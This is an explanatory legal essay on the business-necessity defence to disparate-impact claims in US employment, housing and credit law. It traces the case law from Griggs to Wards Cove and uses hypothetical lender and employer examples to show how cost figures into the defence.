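# The business-necessity defence to disparate-impact claims, and when a cheaper model counts as necessary

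## How a disparate-impact claim works and where cost enters

In United States discrimination law, disparate impact is harm that a neutral policy causes disproportionately to a protected group, whether or not anyone intended it. For example, a minimum height for police recruits keeps out more women than men. Disparate treatment, the more familiar kind of discrimination, means treating people differently because of a protected trait such as race or sex. A plaintiff has to prove intent for disparate treatment but not for disparate impact. The defendant can answer a disparate-impact claim by justifying the policy, a defence known as business necessity.

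Courts, agencies and scholars have argued for half a century over how much business necessity requires. A practice might be necessary because nobody could do the job safely without it, or only in the looser sense that it helps the business, for example by saving money. This question now matters in practice to firms that screen loan or job applicants with predictive models. Such a firm may have to choose among several models, each with a price and a measured error rate, and the cheapest may have the largest disparate impact.

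### *Griggs v. Duke Power*

The Supreme Court set out the doctrine in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), a case about a power station in Draper, North Carolina. The plant had five departments, and Duke Power let Black workers into only one, Labor, until Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 (the federal statute on employment discrimination) took effect on 2 July 1965. The best-paid job in Labor paid less than the worst-paid job in the other four departments. Since 1955 the company had required a high-school diploma from anyone starting outside Labor. In 1965 it stopped barring Black workers from the other departments outright and made the diploma a condition of transferring out of Labor. On the day Title VII took effect, it also began requiring new recruits outside Labor to pass two commercial aptitude tests, the Wonderlic Personnel Test, which purports to measure general intelligence,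 and the Bennett Mechanical Comprehension Test. From September 1965, existing workers without a diploma could transfer by passing both tests. The pass marks were near the national median for high-school graduates, so about half of all graduates would have failed.

Thirteen of the plant's fourteen Black employees sued. The Court used figures from outside the plant to show whom the requirements excluded. In the 1960 census, 34% of white men in North Carolina had finished high school, compared with 12% of Black men. In a case before the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, the federal agency that handles job-discrimination complaints, 58% of white candidates and 6% of Black candidates had passed a battery of tests that included the Wonderlic and the Bennett.

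The court of appeals had found no discriminatory purpose behind the requirements. Chief Justice Warren Burger, writing for a unanimous Court, did not disturb that finding but still ruled for the workers. He wrote that Title VII covers practices that are "fair in form, but discriminatory in operation", and that an employer using such a practice must show that it has a manifest relationship to the job. Duke Power could not show this. It had never studied whether the diploma or the tests predicted performance, and a vice-president testified only that the company expected them to raise the general quality of its workforce. Employees who had neither the diploma nor a test score continued to do the work satisfactorily and win promotions.

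In Griggs v. Duke Power, Chief Justice Burger called business necessity the touchstone, then explained it in the next sentence as whether the practice relates to job performance. A practice can relate to performance without being necessary for it, and much of the later argument comes from this difference. The Court did not decide whether saving money would be a sufficient defence, because Duke Power based its defence on the quality of its workforce.

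### Disparity, justification, alternative

A claim under Title VII now runs in three steps, and the burden of proof changes hands between them.

The plaintiff must first identify a particular employment practice and prove that it causes a disparity. The usual measure is the adverse impact ratio, which is the protected group's selection or approval rate divided by the comparison group's rate. In *Griggs*, the census figures give a ratio of 12 to 34, or 0.35, for the diploma, and the test results give 0.10. In 1978 four federal agencies adopted a rule of thumb in their Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, under which a ratio below four-fifths (0.8) generally counted as evidence of adverse impact. They meant it as a guide to their own enforcement. A smaller gap could still matter if it was statistically and practically significant, and a larger one might not if it was based on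 very few people.

A known weakness of the ratio is that it depends on whether one counts acceptances or refusals. If an employer accepts 98% of white applicants and 90% of Black applicants, the ratio is 0.92, well above the four-fifths threshold, although the employer refuses Black applicants five times as often. Courts therefore also ask whether chance could explain the gap, and commonly look for a difference of more than two or three standard deviations.

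Once the plaintiff has proved the disparity, the employer has to justify the practice. Under Title VII the employer bears the full burden of proof, so it must persuade the court, not just offer a plausible reason for the plaintiff to refute. It must prove that the practice is "job related" and "consistent with business necessity". Congress added those words to the statute in 1991, and how strict they are is still disputed; the Justice Department gave its view in a 2026 opinion. The standard way to meet the burden is validation, meaning evidence that a test or score predicts what the employer uses it to predict.

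An employer that proves business necessity can still lose if there is a less discriminatory alternative, meaning another practice that serves the employer's purpose with less disparate impact. The plaintiff must prove that the alternative exists and that the employer refuses to adopt it. Housing cases follow the same outline, but the last step is less certain. According to *HUD rescinds disparate impact regulations* (2026), a client alert from the law firm Nixon Peabody, whether the burden of proof returns to the plaintiff at that step depends on the court.

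Cost can enter a disparate-impact case when the employer justifies its practice or when the parties argue about an alternative, and the stage affects who loses if the evidence is thin. An employer that justifies a test by its low cost must document the saving, or the defence fails. If the employer instead proves that the test predicts performance and objects that the plaintiff's proposed replacement is too expensive, the plaintiff has to show that the replacement would serve the employer's purpose. The plaintiff may then lose if nobody can say what the replacement would cost, so a well-advised defendant will want to raise cost at this later stage.

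### Where a plaintiff can bring the claim

Which steps apply, and whether the claim exists at all, depends on the statute. The position in December 2026 is this:

| Law | Field | Where the liability comes from | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Title VII | Employment | *Griggs* (1971); in the statute itself since 1991 | Stands. Federal agencies have orders to give it low priority, but workers can sue |
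| Fair Housing Act | Housing, including mortgages | The Supreme Court's *Inclusive Communities* decision (2015) | Stands. The housing department has proposed to delete its rule but has not done so |
| Equal Credit Opportunity Act | Credit of every kind | The "effects test" in the old federal regulation | A federal rule in force since 21 July 2026 denies the liability; two lawsuits challenge that rule |
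| State law | Varies by state | State statutes, regulations and court decisions | Independent of the federal changes; fourteen attorneys general have said they will keep enforcing it |

Executive Order 14281, which President Trump signed on 23 April 2025, led to most of the changes in the last column. It declared a policy of eliminating disparate-impact liability "in all contexts to the maximum degree possible", and told agencies to give enforcement low priority and to review their regulations. An executive order cannot amend a statute, so the Title VII provision survives it. In a January 2026 proposal, the Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD, 2026) repeats the order's main charge, that the doctrine creates a "near insurmountable presumption of discrimination" wherever outcomes differ. This exaggerates the burden the three steps impose. A disparity obliges the defendant to justify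 its practice, and a defendant with a validated test has a real defence. The order's practical complaint, that employers give up useful tests because they fear being sued, is stronger. In a second proposal, of August 2026, HUD (2026) adds the constitutional argument that an organisation that wants to avoid liability has to count outcomes by race and may then adjust them by race, which the Equal Protection Clause forbids.

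Agencies have acted on the order at different speeds. In December 2025, the Justice Department removed disparate impact from its regulations under Title VI, the part of the Civil Rights Act that governs recipients of federal money. Private plaintiffs lost little, because the Supreme Court had already held in *Alexander v. Sandoval* (2001) that they could not enforce such regulations. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces the credit statute against many nonbank lenders, followed with its own withdrawal in August 2026.

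In January 2026 HUD proposed deleting its disparate-impact rule without replacing it, but the deletion is not yet final, as the word "rescinds" in Nixon Peabody's title suggests it is. HUD first wrote the rule in 2013. Two years later the Supreme Court held in *Texas Department of Housing and Community Affairs v. Inclusive Communities Project* that the Fair Housing Act itself allows disparate-impact claims, with limits. HUD rewrote the rule in 2020 to reflect that decision, but a federal court in Massachusetts blocked the new version before it took effect, and HUD (2023) restored the 2013 version. HUD now reasons that since *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024) courts no longer defer to an agency's reading of a statute, so it can leave the interpretation to them. It does not deny that disparate-impact claims in housing are valid, and it maintains that the deletion would not change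 anyone's rights or obligations. Georgetown Law's *What HUD's Disparate Impact Proposal Means for Housing Justice* expects the change to narrow one of the few options left to people at risk of losing stable housing.

The August proposal extended the plan to HUD's own Title VI regulations and reopened the comment period, but only for the new material. Williams (2026), of the National Low Income Housing Coalition, gives 9 October as the closing date. No final rule had appeared by early December, so the 2023 rule is still part of HUD's regulations. If HUD deletes it, the *Inclusive Communities* decision will remain, but the agency's account of who must prove what will be gone.

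The law has changed most sharply in credit. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) covers car loans, credit cards and business loans as well as mortgages, and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) implements it through Regulation B. The old Regulation B cited *Griggs* by name and contained an effects test. Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026) explains that, under this test, a neutral policy with a disproportionate effect was open to challenge unless it met a legitimate business need that the creditor could not reasonably meet by less disparate means. On 22 April 2026 the bureau published a final rule that removed the test and "affirmatively stated that ECOA does not recognize disparate-impact liability", according to the summary on the CFPB's *12 CFR Part 1002* page. Neutral criteria now violate the federal regulation only if a creditor designs or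 applies them as intentional proxies for a protected trait. Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul* (2026) notes that the bureau had never taken this position in the statute's nearly fifty years, and that most of the roughly 64,500 comments it received opposed the change.

The CFPB's case for the rule is partly about cost. *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau* (2026), a review by the Government Accountability Office, reports that the bureau expects lenders to save on compliance and litigation but has no data to estimate how much. The bureau also accepts that some consumers may face greater barriers to credit.

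Two groups of plaintiffs have sued. The National Fair Housing Alliance (NFHA) filed in Washington on 27 May 2026. NFHA's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026) lists three co-plaintiffs: the advocacy group Rise Economy; BLDS, a statistical consultancy; and SolasAI, which sells software for finding less discriminatory models and so has a commercial stake in the doctrine. According to Consumer Finance Monitor (2026), a blog on financial regulation, the plaintiffs did not ask for a preliminary injunction, so the rule took effect on schedule. The blog also reports that Judge Beryl Howell has scheduled written arguments through 12 January 2027. The second group sued on 29 October. Rouzer (2026) announced that suit in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* for the National Consumer Law Center, which, together with the Legal Defense Fund, represents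 the National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers.

Consumer Finance Monitor expects the dispute to reach the Supreme Court and thinks the CFPB may well win there, because the credit statute lacks the language that usually supports disparate-impact claims. That argument is fair because the Court in *Inclusive Communities* relied on a phrase in the Fair Housing Act about making housing "otherwise" unavailable. The credit statute has no comparable phrase and only forbids discrimination on the basis of race, sex and the other listed traits. The plaintiffs' side can reply that congressional committee reports from the 1970s pointed creditors to *Griggs*, but the present Court gives committee reports little weight. *Loper Bright* helps HUD but weakens the CFPB's position, since a judge owes the bureau's new reading no deference. A borrower can therefore still plead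 disparate impact under the statute itself. The lender would reply by citing a section of the same statute that protects creditors who conform in good faith to an official rule, even one that a court later strikes down.

State law is now the surest basis for a disparate-impact claim over ordinary consumer credit, at least in states that recognise such claims. Smith (2026), in *NFHA Commends State Attorneys General for Affirming Key Antidiscrimination Protections*, reports that fourteen attorneys general issued joint guidance on 17 September 2026 covering housing, lending, employment, education and health care. The signatories to the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office's *Multistate Guidance on Antidiscrimination Protections* include California, New York, Illinois and Washington. They maintain that neither the President nor an agency can rewrite a statute, and say they will continue to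 enforce the state and federal protections. The guidance creates no new obligations. It states that the specific needs of a business may excuse a disparity in hiring, which either side could cite in a dispute about cost.

### Four kinds of saving

A defendant who says that its model is cheaper may mean quite different things.

The simplest kind of cost is operating cost, which is what the firm pays to build, license, run or replace the model. A lender might prefer a score that costs 40 cents an application to one that costs 90 cents. This kind of saving is not evidence about the applicants, because the cheaper score would still cost 40 cents if it predicted nothing.

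Error cost is what the model's wrong predictions cost the business. When a lender approves someone who then defaults, it loses part of the principal. When it refuses someone who would have repaid, it loses the interest, but its books don't show that loss because a refused applicant has no repayment record. Lenders' estimates of error cost therefore tend to rest on defaults alone. Because error cost follows from accuracy, proof of it overlaps with validation, and a defendant can present it as a matter of how well the model performs, which is much harder to do with an operating cost.

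A model can also add revenue. A lender could tune one to find the customers who will bring in the most money, such as those who carry a balance for years or accept a high rate without shopping around. These customers may be no safer than the ones the lender turns away. Revenue can count in favour of the alternative too, since a model that approves more people may bring in more business. Rouzer cites an estimate that financial institutions would gain $2 billion in yearly revenue if they gave Black customers access to their products at the same rates as white customers. That figure appears in a press release from one side's lawyers. It covers the whole industry and measures revenue, not profit, so a lender cannot use it to work out what a particular model would earn.

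Searching for an alternative model and switching to it are also operating costs, but they should be treated separately because the firm pays them once. The firm has to train and compare candidate models, validate the one it chooses, and possibly pay a vendor a penalty for leaving early. If these costs total $90,000 and the new model lasts three years, they come to $30,000 a year. A defendant who counts the full $90,000 against a single year's profit makes the switch look three times as expensive as it is. The firm also has to pay for the search before it knows whether a suitable alternative exists.

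### A lender with two models

A hypothetical lender illustrates how these amounts compare. Each year, 80,000 white people and 20,000 Black people apply to it for loans. The lender uses Model A, and a plaintiff proposes Model B, which would result in the same number of loans but to a somewhat different set of people.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| White applicants approved | 43,200 (54%) | 41,600 (52%) |
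| Black applicants approved | 6,800 (34%) | 8,400 (42%) |
| Adverse impact ratio | 0.63 | 0.81 |
| Loans made | 50,000 | 50,000 |
| Defaults | 2,000 (4.0%) | 2,050 (4.1%) |
| Losses at $6,000 a default | $12.0 million | $12.3 million |
| Additional operating cost | none | $50,000 |
| Yearly profit | $10 million | $9.65 million |

Model B produces 50 more defaults a year, which at $6,000 each cost the lender $300,000. It also costs 50 cents more per application to run, or $50,000 over 100,000 applications. The total is $350,000 a year, of which six-sevenths is error cost and the rest is operating cost. The example assumes that the loans are alike in size and interest rate, so neither model brings in more revenue, and that searching and switching cost nothing. It also treats the default rates as long-run averages and ignores chance variation from year to year.

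For that money, the lender approves 1,600 more Black applicants, at a cost of about $219 each, and 1,600 fewer white applicants, because the number of loans stays the same. If the two models disagree about nobody else, 50 more of the newly approved borrowers default than would have among the 1,600 they replace, which makes their default rate about three percentage points higher. Across the whole loan book, the default rate is a tenth of a percentage point higher.

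The $350,000 is 3.5% of profit, $7 a loan or $3.50 an application. Some of these figures make it look larger than others, so each side will use the one that helps its case.

Model A falls well short of the four-fifths rule, and Model B just passes. With this many applicants, though, chance doesn't explain the gap in approval rates under either model. The gap is about 50 standard deviations under A and about 25 under B. Switching to B would reduce the disparity but not remove it, so a later plaintiff could in principle challenge B too.

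The governing law depends on the type of loan. If the loans are mortgages, the applicants can sue under the Fair Housing Act. If they are car loans, the federal claim falls under the credit statute, where the CFPB's rule is now an obstacle, and the applicants will do better under state law if their state allows the claim. In either case, the applicants would have little trouble proving the disparity, and the lender could probably validate Model A as a predictor of default. The case would then depend on whether the lender may refuse Model B over a cost of $350,000 a year.

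## The strict reading: the practice must be needed for the work

On the strictest reading of business necessity, an employer must need the challenged practice to get the work done safely and well. A practice that only helps does not qualify. A federal appeals court gave this reading its standard wording in 1971, shortly after *Griggs*, in a case about seniority at a tobacco factory.

### Safe and efficient operation

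Until May 1962 the Lorillard plant in Greensboro, North Carolina, hired Black workers only into the four departments with the lowest pay and the least desirable jobs. Lorillard then dropped that policy, but seniority still counted only within a department. A Black worker who transferred started again in an entry-level job at entry-level pay, behind white colleagues hired at the same time. The hiring policy had ended before Title VII took effect, so the workers could not sue over it and challenged the seniority rules instead.

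In *Robinson v. Lorillard Corporation* (1971), Lorillard and the union argued that the rules served a business purpose and that business necessity dictated them, using the two terms interchangeably in their briefs. The Fourth Circuit held that the terms mean different things. Almost any practice has some business purpose. To justify a disparate impact, an overriding purpose must make the practice "necessary to the safe and efficient operation of the business". The purpose must be compelling enough to outweigh the racial effect, and the practice must achieve it. There must also be no acceptable alternative that would achieve it better, or equally well with less racial effect.

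The court wrote in a footnote that economy and efficiency would often be relevant, but that "dollar cost alone is not determinative". An employer can therefore cite a saving in support of its defence but cannot rely on the saving alone. The court also held that the risk of a costly strike from changing the seniority rules did not excuse them, because an employer and a union cannot bargain away rights under Title VII. It upheld an order requiring Lorillard to pay transferred workers their old wage until they reached a job that paid as much.

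*Robinson* doesn't settle how to treat an alternative that does the same work but costs more. A plaintiff can argue that the alternative is equally effective, and a defendant can reply that its higher cost makes it less efficient.

Mollica (2022), in *The Unfinished Mission of Title VII*, places such decisions between 1965 and 1976, when courts treated the statute as economic legislation against Black unemployment and poverty. On this account, a strict test made sense even for seniority, which unions and employers considered almost sacred. The Supreme Court ended the test's use against genuine seniority systems in *Teamsters v. United States* (1977) by holding that Title VII protects them. *Robinson* is no longer good law on seniority, but courts came to apply its wording of the necessity test to other practices.

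### Evidence in place of judgment

The Supreme Court took up the question of proof in a case about a paper mill in Roanoke Rapids, North Carolina. Albemarle Paper required a high-school diploma and test scores for its more skilled jobs, and one of its tests was the Wonderlic, which Duke Power had also used. As the trial approached, the company hired an industrial psychologist, who compared workers' scores with their supervisors' ratings and found statistically significant correlations in several groups of jobs.

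The U.S. Supreme Court found this study inadequate in *Albemarle Paper Co. v. Moody* (1975). Nobody had analysed which skills the jobs required, and the supervisors' ratings were subjective. The psychologist had also concentrated on jobs near the top of the mill's lines of promotion, but the company gave the tests to people entering at the bottom. High scores among the best senior workers do not show that a newcomer needs the same score.

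Two years later, in *Dothard v. Rawlinson* (1977), the U.S. Supreme Court applied the same demand for evidence to height and weight minimums for prison guards. Alabama had rejected Dianne Rawlinson, a graduate in correctional psychology, because she weighed less than the statutory minimum of 120 pounds. The statute also set a minimum height of 5 feet 2 inches. The Court relied on national figures showing that the two limits together would exclude 41.13% of women and under 1% of men, an adverse impact ratio of about 0.59.

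Alabama argued that guards need strength and that size indicates strength, but produced no evidence for the connection. The Court replied that a state wanting strong guards can test applicants' strength directly. In a footnote, it wrote that a practice with a discriminatory effect must be "necessary to safe and efficient job performance", which is close to the wording of *Robinson*.

Advocates of the strict reading rely heavily on that footnote, but it gives them weak support. The Court was answering Alabama's argument that a rule in a state statute deserves more deference than a private employer's rule. Alabama would have lost under almost any standard because it had offered no evidence, as Justice William Rehnquist pointed out in a separate opinion. With better evidence, he wrote, a state might justify height and weight limits because they predict strength well enough or because guards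 need to look strong.

### What validation proves

Several of Albemarle's mistakes correspond to rules in the Uniform Guidelines of 1978, according to the course notes *Notes on Albemarle Paper v. Moody and Washington v. Davis*. The Guidelines, which the federal government has since moved to rescind, describe three ways to validate a test. An employer can show that the test is a sample of the job, as a typing test is for a typist. It can show that the test measures an underlying trait the job requires, such as stamina. Or it can show statistically that people with higher scores do the job better. This last method, called criterion-related validation, is closest to what a lender does when it checks a credit model against repayment records.

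A criterion-related study begins with a job analysis, which identifies the important tasks and what they demand. The employer then chooses a criterion, meaning a measure of how well people perform those tasks, such as output, errors or supervisors' ratings. It collects test scores and criterion measures for the same people and calculates the correlation between the two. The correlation usually counts as significant if chance alone would produce one that strong less than one time in twenty.

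Under the Guidelines, the employer must also look for alternatives as part of the study and, if two procedures are substantially equally valid, use the one with less adverse impact. In a Title VII trial, by contrast, the plaintiff has to prove that an alternative exists. The word "substantially" permits a small loss of accuracy, which *Robinson*'s "equally well" does not obviously allow.

An invented example shows how much a successful study leaves unanswered. A delivery company hires 100 men and 100 women without looking at their scores on a strength test, which range from 1 to 4. A year later it rates each person's work as satisfactory or unsatisfactory. There are 50 people at each score, and the number rated satisfactory rises from 30 at score 1 to 35 at score 2, 40 at score 3 and 45 at score 4. The correlation between score and rating is about 0.26, where 0 means no relationship and 1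 a perfect one. With 200 people, chance alone would produce a correlation that strong in fewer than one in a thousand studies.

The company has validated its test and now has to choose a pass mark. Among the women, 35 scored 1, 28 scored 2, 22 scored 3 and 15 scored 4. Among the men, 15 scored 1, 22 scored 2, 28 scored 3 and 35 scored 4.

| Pass mark | People who pass | Satisfactory among those who pass | Satisfactory among those who fail | Adverse impact ratio |
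|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 200 | 75% | – | 1.00 |
| 2 | 150 | 80% | 60% | 0.76 |
| 3 | 100 | 85% | 65% | 0.59 |
| 4 | 50 | 90% | 70% | 0.43 |

The correlation is the same whichever pass mark the company picks, so the company cannot use it to determine which one the job requires. Each increase in the pass mark produces a slightly better workforce and excludes more women. At every pass mark, most of the people the company would reject can do the work.

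The study has other limits. Scores account for only about 7% of the variation in the ratings. If supervisors mark women down unfairly, a test on which women score lower will correlate with the ratings even if it doesn't predict performance. The study also gives the company no evidence on whether another test would predict performance as well while disadvantaging women less.

Under the Guidelines, cutoff scores should match normal expectations of acceptable proficiency in the workforce. The Guidelines also say that enforcers should look closely at a test with a large adverse impact and a low correlation with job performance, even if a large sample makes the correlation statistically significant.

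### A running test for transit police

The leading modern court case for the strict reading is about a pass mark. In 1989 the Southeastern Pennsylvania Transportation Authority (SEPTA), which runs public transport mainly in Philadelphia, began to overhaul its police force. It increased the force from 96 officers to 200, had them patrol alone and on foot, and looked for ways to make them fitter. In 1991 it hired Paul Davis, an exercise physiologist.

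Davis spent about twenty hours riding the trains with officers, then asked twenty experienced officers what the job required. They estimated that it required covering a mile in 11.78 minutes in full equipment. Davis rejected this standard because he believed anyone could meet it. He first chose an aerobic capacity, the body's ability to use oxygen during sustained exercise, of 50 millilitres per kilogram of body weight per minute. He then lowered it to 42.5 because the higher figure would have had a "draconian" effect on women. To show this capacity, applicants had to run 1.5 miles in 12 minutes, and SEPTA disqualified anyone who failed.

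In 1993 and 1996, 55.6% of the men and 6.7% of the women passed the run, an adverse impact ratio of 0.12. By July 1997, 16 of the 234 officers in SEPTA's force were women. That year, five women who had failed the run and the Justice Department sued SEPTA.

SEPTA conceded the disparate impact and defended the cutoff with studies it commissioned after the litigation began. Its statisticians found that officers with higher aerobic capacity made more arrests and won more commendations. The trial judge found the cutoff "readily justifiable" and ruled for SEPTA.

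In *Catherine Natsu Lanning v. Southeastern Pennsylvania Transportation Authority* (1999), the Third Circuit set that ruling aside by two votes to one. It held that a cutoff with a disparate impact must measure "the minimum qualifications necessary for successful performance of the job". SEPTA's studies showed at most that more fitness is better. One of its own experts, Bernard Siskin, had testified that the relationship between fitness and performance was linear, so the data could justify any cutoff. The court answered that, by this reasoning, an employer could exclude virtually all women from any job with a physical element by setting the cutoff high enough.

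The court based its standard on the Civil Rights Act of 1991. In that Act Congress rejected *Wards Cove v. Atonio* (1989), in which the Supreme Court had relaxed the defence, and told courts to follow *Griggs* and the other Supreme Court decisions before *Wards Cove*. The court also reasoned that if a mere relationship to the job were enough, the statute's phrase "consistent with business necessity" would add nothing to "job related".

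Judge Joseph Weis dissented. An earlier bill, which the President vetoed in 1990, had said "required by business necessity", and Weis took the change to "consistent with" as a sign of a weaker standard. He would also have lightened the employer's burden where public safety was at stake.

Weis's textual point is good, and the majority did not really answer it. The majority is stronger on the evidence, because a correlation alone cannot establish a minimum.

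SEPTA asked the Supreme Court to review the decision. The Justice Department opposed the request in its *Brief for the United States in Opposition*, and the Court declined to take the case. The standard therefore binds federal courts in Pennsylvania, New Jersey and Delaware, but the Supreme Court has never adopted or rejected it.

### Why SEPTA still won

The case went back to the same trial judge, who heard five more days of evidence and again ruled for SEPTA. The Third Circuit affirmed in *Catherine Natsu Lanning v. Southeastern Pennsylvania Transportation Authority* (2002), again by two to one.

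The most important new evidence was a study of twelve job standards. People who passed the run met the standards 70% to 90% of the time, and people who failed it met them 5% to 20% of the time. The plaintiffs argued that a cutoff is not a minimum if some people who score below it can do the job. The majority answered that, by this logic, even a 1% chance of success would defeat the test. It read "minimum qualifications" as those that make a person likely to be able to do the job.

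Employers can still fail this standard. The invented delivery company probably would at every pass mark, because at least 60% of the people it rejects would do satisfactory work. SEPTA succeeded because it could show that most of the people it rejected would perform badly. But comparing the average performance of those who passed and those who failed doesn't show where the pass mark should be. Applicants who finished in 12 minutes 10 seconds may have been nearly as capable as those who finished in 11 minutes 50, and much slower applicants may have pulled down the failing group's average.

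Judge Theodore McKee, dissenting, thought SEPTA's own conduct refuted its case. Serving officers often failed the fitness tests, and SEPTA had promoted ten of those who failed. Officers with an aerobic capacity below 37 averaged 13.6 arrests, compared with 13.9 for those at 48 or above. A clerical error in 1991 let in a woman who had failed the run, and she became a decorated officer and one of SEPTA's two defensive-tactics instructors. The majority replied that an arbitrator had stopped SEPTA from disciplining officers who failed, which explains why SEPTA kept them but not why it promoted some of them.

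The two sides also disagreed about how much the test excluded women. The Public Interest Law Center's *Employment Discrimination at SEPTA*, an account by the plaintiffs' lawyers, describes the test as more restrictive than that of any other municipal or transit police force in the country. The majority noted that nearly all the women who trained for the run could pass after moderate training. In 1999, Weis had pointed to a fire department in St Paul, Minnesota, where applicants had to run the same distance 20 seconds faster and 76% of the women passed, compared with 80% of the men. This suggests that preparation matters a great deal, though women who apply to a fire department may be unusually fit.

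As an alternative, McKee proposed that SEPTA test recruits when they graduated from the police academy, up to two and a half years after they applied. Women would then have time to train, and SEPTA would know that its new officers were fit when they started work. The majority rejected the idea in one sentence and mentioned that it would raise SEPTA's costs and make recruitment harder to plan, but gave no figure. So even a court that had adopted the strict reading let an unmeasured cost count against an alternative that might have served the employer's purpose better. According to a passage quoted in *Third Circuit's Lanning v. SEPTA Decision* (Sharf, 1999), SEPTA had never tried to find out whether a test with a less severe impact existed.

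### Habit, quality and the price of proof

Defenders of the strict reading argue that a weaker one lets an employer excuse exclusion that rests on habit or convenience. An employer may sincerely want taller guards or faster police because the people who have always done the job were tall or fast. The Third Circuit reasoned in 1999 that job requirements can carry over old prejudices in this way, so a court that defers to the employer's idea of a desirable worker will miss the discrimination it is supposed to find. *Dothard* supports this argument, because Alabama offered no evidence to justify its limits.

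Critics answer that hardly any practice is indispensable, since some competitor usually manages without it. In *Wards Cove* the Supreme Court worried that employers who could not meet so strict a standard would hire to a quota to protect themselves. The 1999 *Lanning* majority replied that an employer whose cutoff fails may validate a lower one, or drop the test and pay officers bonuses for fitness. Both suggestions are workable. The majority also suggested separate cutoffs for men and women that would exclude 80% of each. That is harder to reconcile with the 1991 Act, which forbids different cutoff scores on the basis of sex, although another appeals court later accepted sex-specific fitness standards at the FBI.

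A more serious criticism concerns the quality of the workers hired. The Federalist Society's *The U.S. Department of Education and Two Court Decisions Probe the Limits* objects that under *Lanning* an employer breaks the law by using a test to find the best candidates when the test has a significant disparate impact. Giving up the test can leave the employer with fewer satisfactory workers. If the delivery company needs 50 workers, it gets 45 satisfactory ones by picking from those who scored 4, but 37 or 38 by picking without the test.

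The 1999 majority left room for ranking candidates by score, but only in the rare case where an exam covers nearly everything a job involves, as a typing test might. For most jobs, then, the strict reading makes employers give up some useful information. Its defenders have to argue that the opportunities it opens are worth that loss, and they would be more candid if they admitted the loss.

Validation is also expensive. Besides paying a psychologist, an employer running a criterion-related study needs scores and ratings for about 114 workers to have a four-in-five chance of detecting a correlation of 0.26. A firm that hires ten people a year would take more than eleven years to collect them. The Guidelines let firms pool their data or borrow another employer's study, but the borrower has to show that the jobs are alike. When SEPTA tried to rely on a study of police in Anne Arundel County,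 Maryland, the 1999 majority objected that nobody had shown the work was comparable. An employer can also avoid the expense by choosing a method with no disparate impact, because it then has nothing to justify.

The complaint about expense is much weaker for a large lender, which already has thousands of repayment records and can test a model against them cheaply. But the idea of a minimum qualification fits lending badly. The hypothetical lender with two models makes about $440 on each loan before default losses and loses $6,000 on each default, so it roughly breaks even on an applicant with a 7% chance of defaulting. An applicant with a 10% chance is very likely to repay and would easily satisfy the 2002 version of the *Lanning* standard, yet the lender would expect to lose about $160 on the loan. A court therefore cannot decide how likely a borrower must be to repay without considering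 what the loan earns, whereas it can decide what a police officer must be able to do without considering the employer's profits.

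## The deferential reading: a legitimate purpose is enough

On the deferential reading, an employer can justify a practice that serves a legitimate business purpose, even if the business could manage without it. The invented delivery company could use any of its pass marks, because workers with higher scores did better, no matter how many of the people it rejected could have done the job. Supporters rely on three Supreme Court decisions from 1979 to 1989 and, since June 2026, on a Justice Department opinion that goes further than any of the three.

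### Methadone and the New York subway

In the 1970s the New York City Transit Authority refused to employ anyone who used narcotics, including methadone, which clinics prescribe to treat heroin addiction. Two dismissed employees and two rejected applicants, all of whom had been on methadone, sued. They pointed out that 81% of the employees the Authority had referred for suspected drug use were Black or Hispanic, as were about 63% of the patients in the city's public methadone programmes.

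In *New York City Transit Authority v. Beazer* (1979), the Supreme Court found these figures weak, partly because the first did not show how many of those employees took methadone. It added in a footnote that the Authority would have won anyway. The trial judge had found that safety required keeping methadone users out of about a quarter of the Authority's jobs. For the remaining jobs, the Court accepted that the goals of safety and efficiency were "significantly served by" the rule "even if they do not require" it.

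The deferential reading starts from that footnote, much as the strict one relies on a footnote in *Dothard*. The footnote is weak support because the Court had already found the proof of disparity inadequate. Justice Byron White, who ten years later wrote the Court's most deferential opinion on business necessity, dissented. He objected that the rule excluded many successfully treated patients who were indistinguishable from the general population.

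### From a Texas bank to the Alaskan canneries

Clara Watson, a Black teller at a bank in Fort Worth, applied for four promotions in 1980 and 1981. All four went to white candidates. The bank, which had about 80 employees, had no formal criteria for promotion and left the choice to supervisors. The supervisors who turned Watson down were all white. In *Watson v. Fort Worth Bank & Trust* (1988), the Supreme Court held that workers could bring disparate-impact claims against subjective judgments like these as well as tests.

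The justices divided over how an employer could defend such a judgment. Justice Sandra Day O'Connor, writing for four of the eight who took part, doubted that anyone could validate a supervisor's opinion of a candidate's loyalty or tact, and feared that employers would adopt hiring quotas instead. Her plurality would have required the employer only to produce evidence of a legitimate reason, while the burden of persuasion stayed with the plaintiff. It also thought judges were less competent than employers to restructure a business. Justice Harry Blackmun, writing for three justices, replied that this came close to the rules for disparate treatment, where a legitimate reason is normally enough. He added that psychologists do have ways to validate subjective assessments.

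O'Connor's approach won a majority the next year, in a case about salmon canneries in remote parts of Alaska. Several companies ran the canneries, which opened for the summer salmon run. Filipino workers, supplied through a union hiring hall, and Alaska Natives from nearby villages did most of the unskilled work on the canning lines. The other jobs included machinist, engineer, cook and bookkeeper. Nearly all of them paid more, and they went mostly to white workers, whom the companies recruited over the winter in Washington and Oregon. The two groups slept in separate dormitories and ate in separate mess halls. In 1974 a group of cannery workers sued. They blamed the racial split in jobs on the separate recruitment, a preference for relatives and former employees, the lack of objective criteria and the companies' practice of not promoting from within.

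In *Wards Cove Packing Co. v. Atonio* (1989), the Court held by five votes to four that the workers had relied on the wrong comparison. A high proportion of nonwhite workers on the canning line did not show that the companies turned away qualified nonwhite engineers. White, writing for the majority, instructed the lower courts that if the workers produced better statistics, they should consider whether the disputed practice furthered the companies' legitimate goals as employers "in a significant way". The practice did not have to be "essential" or "indispensable", a standard that White thought almost no employer could meet. But an insubstantial justification was not enough, because employers could then use spurious rules to discriminate. As in the *Watson* plurality, the employer only had to produce evidence of its justification, and the plaintiff had to persuade the court.

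This test still constrains employers somewhat. Recruiting engineers in cities where engineers live probably serves a cannery in a significant way, but a preference for relatives is harder to defend. The Court left those questions to the lower courts. Justice John Paul Stevens, dissenting, compared the industry to a plantation economy and accused the majority of lifting the burden *Griggs* had placed on employers to prove the defence.

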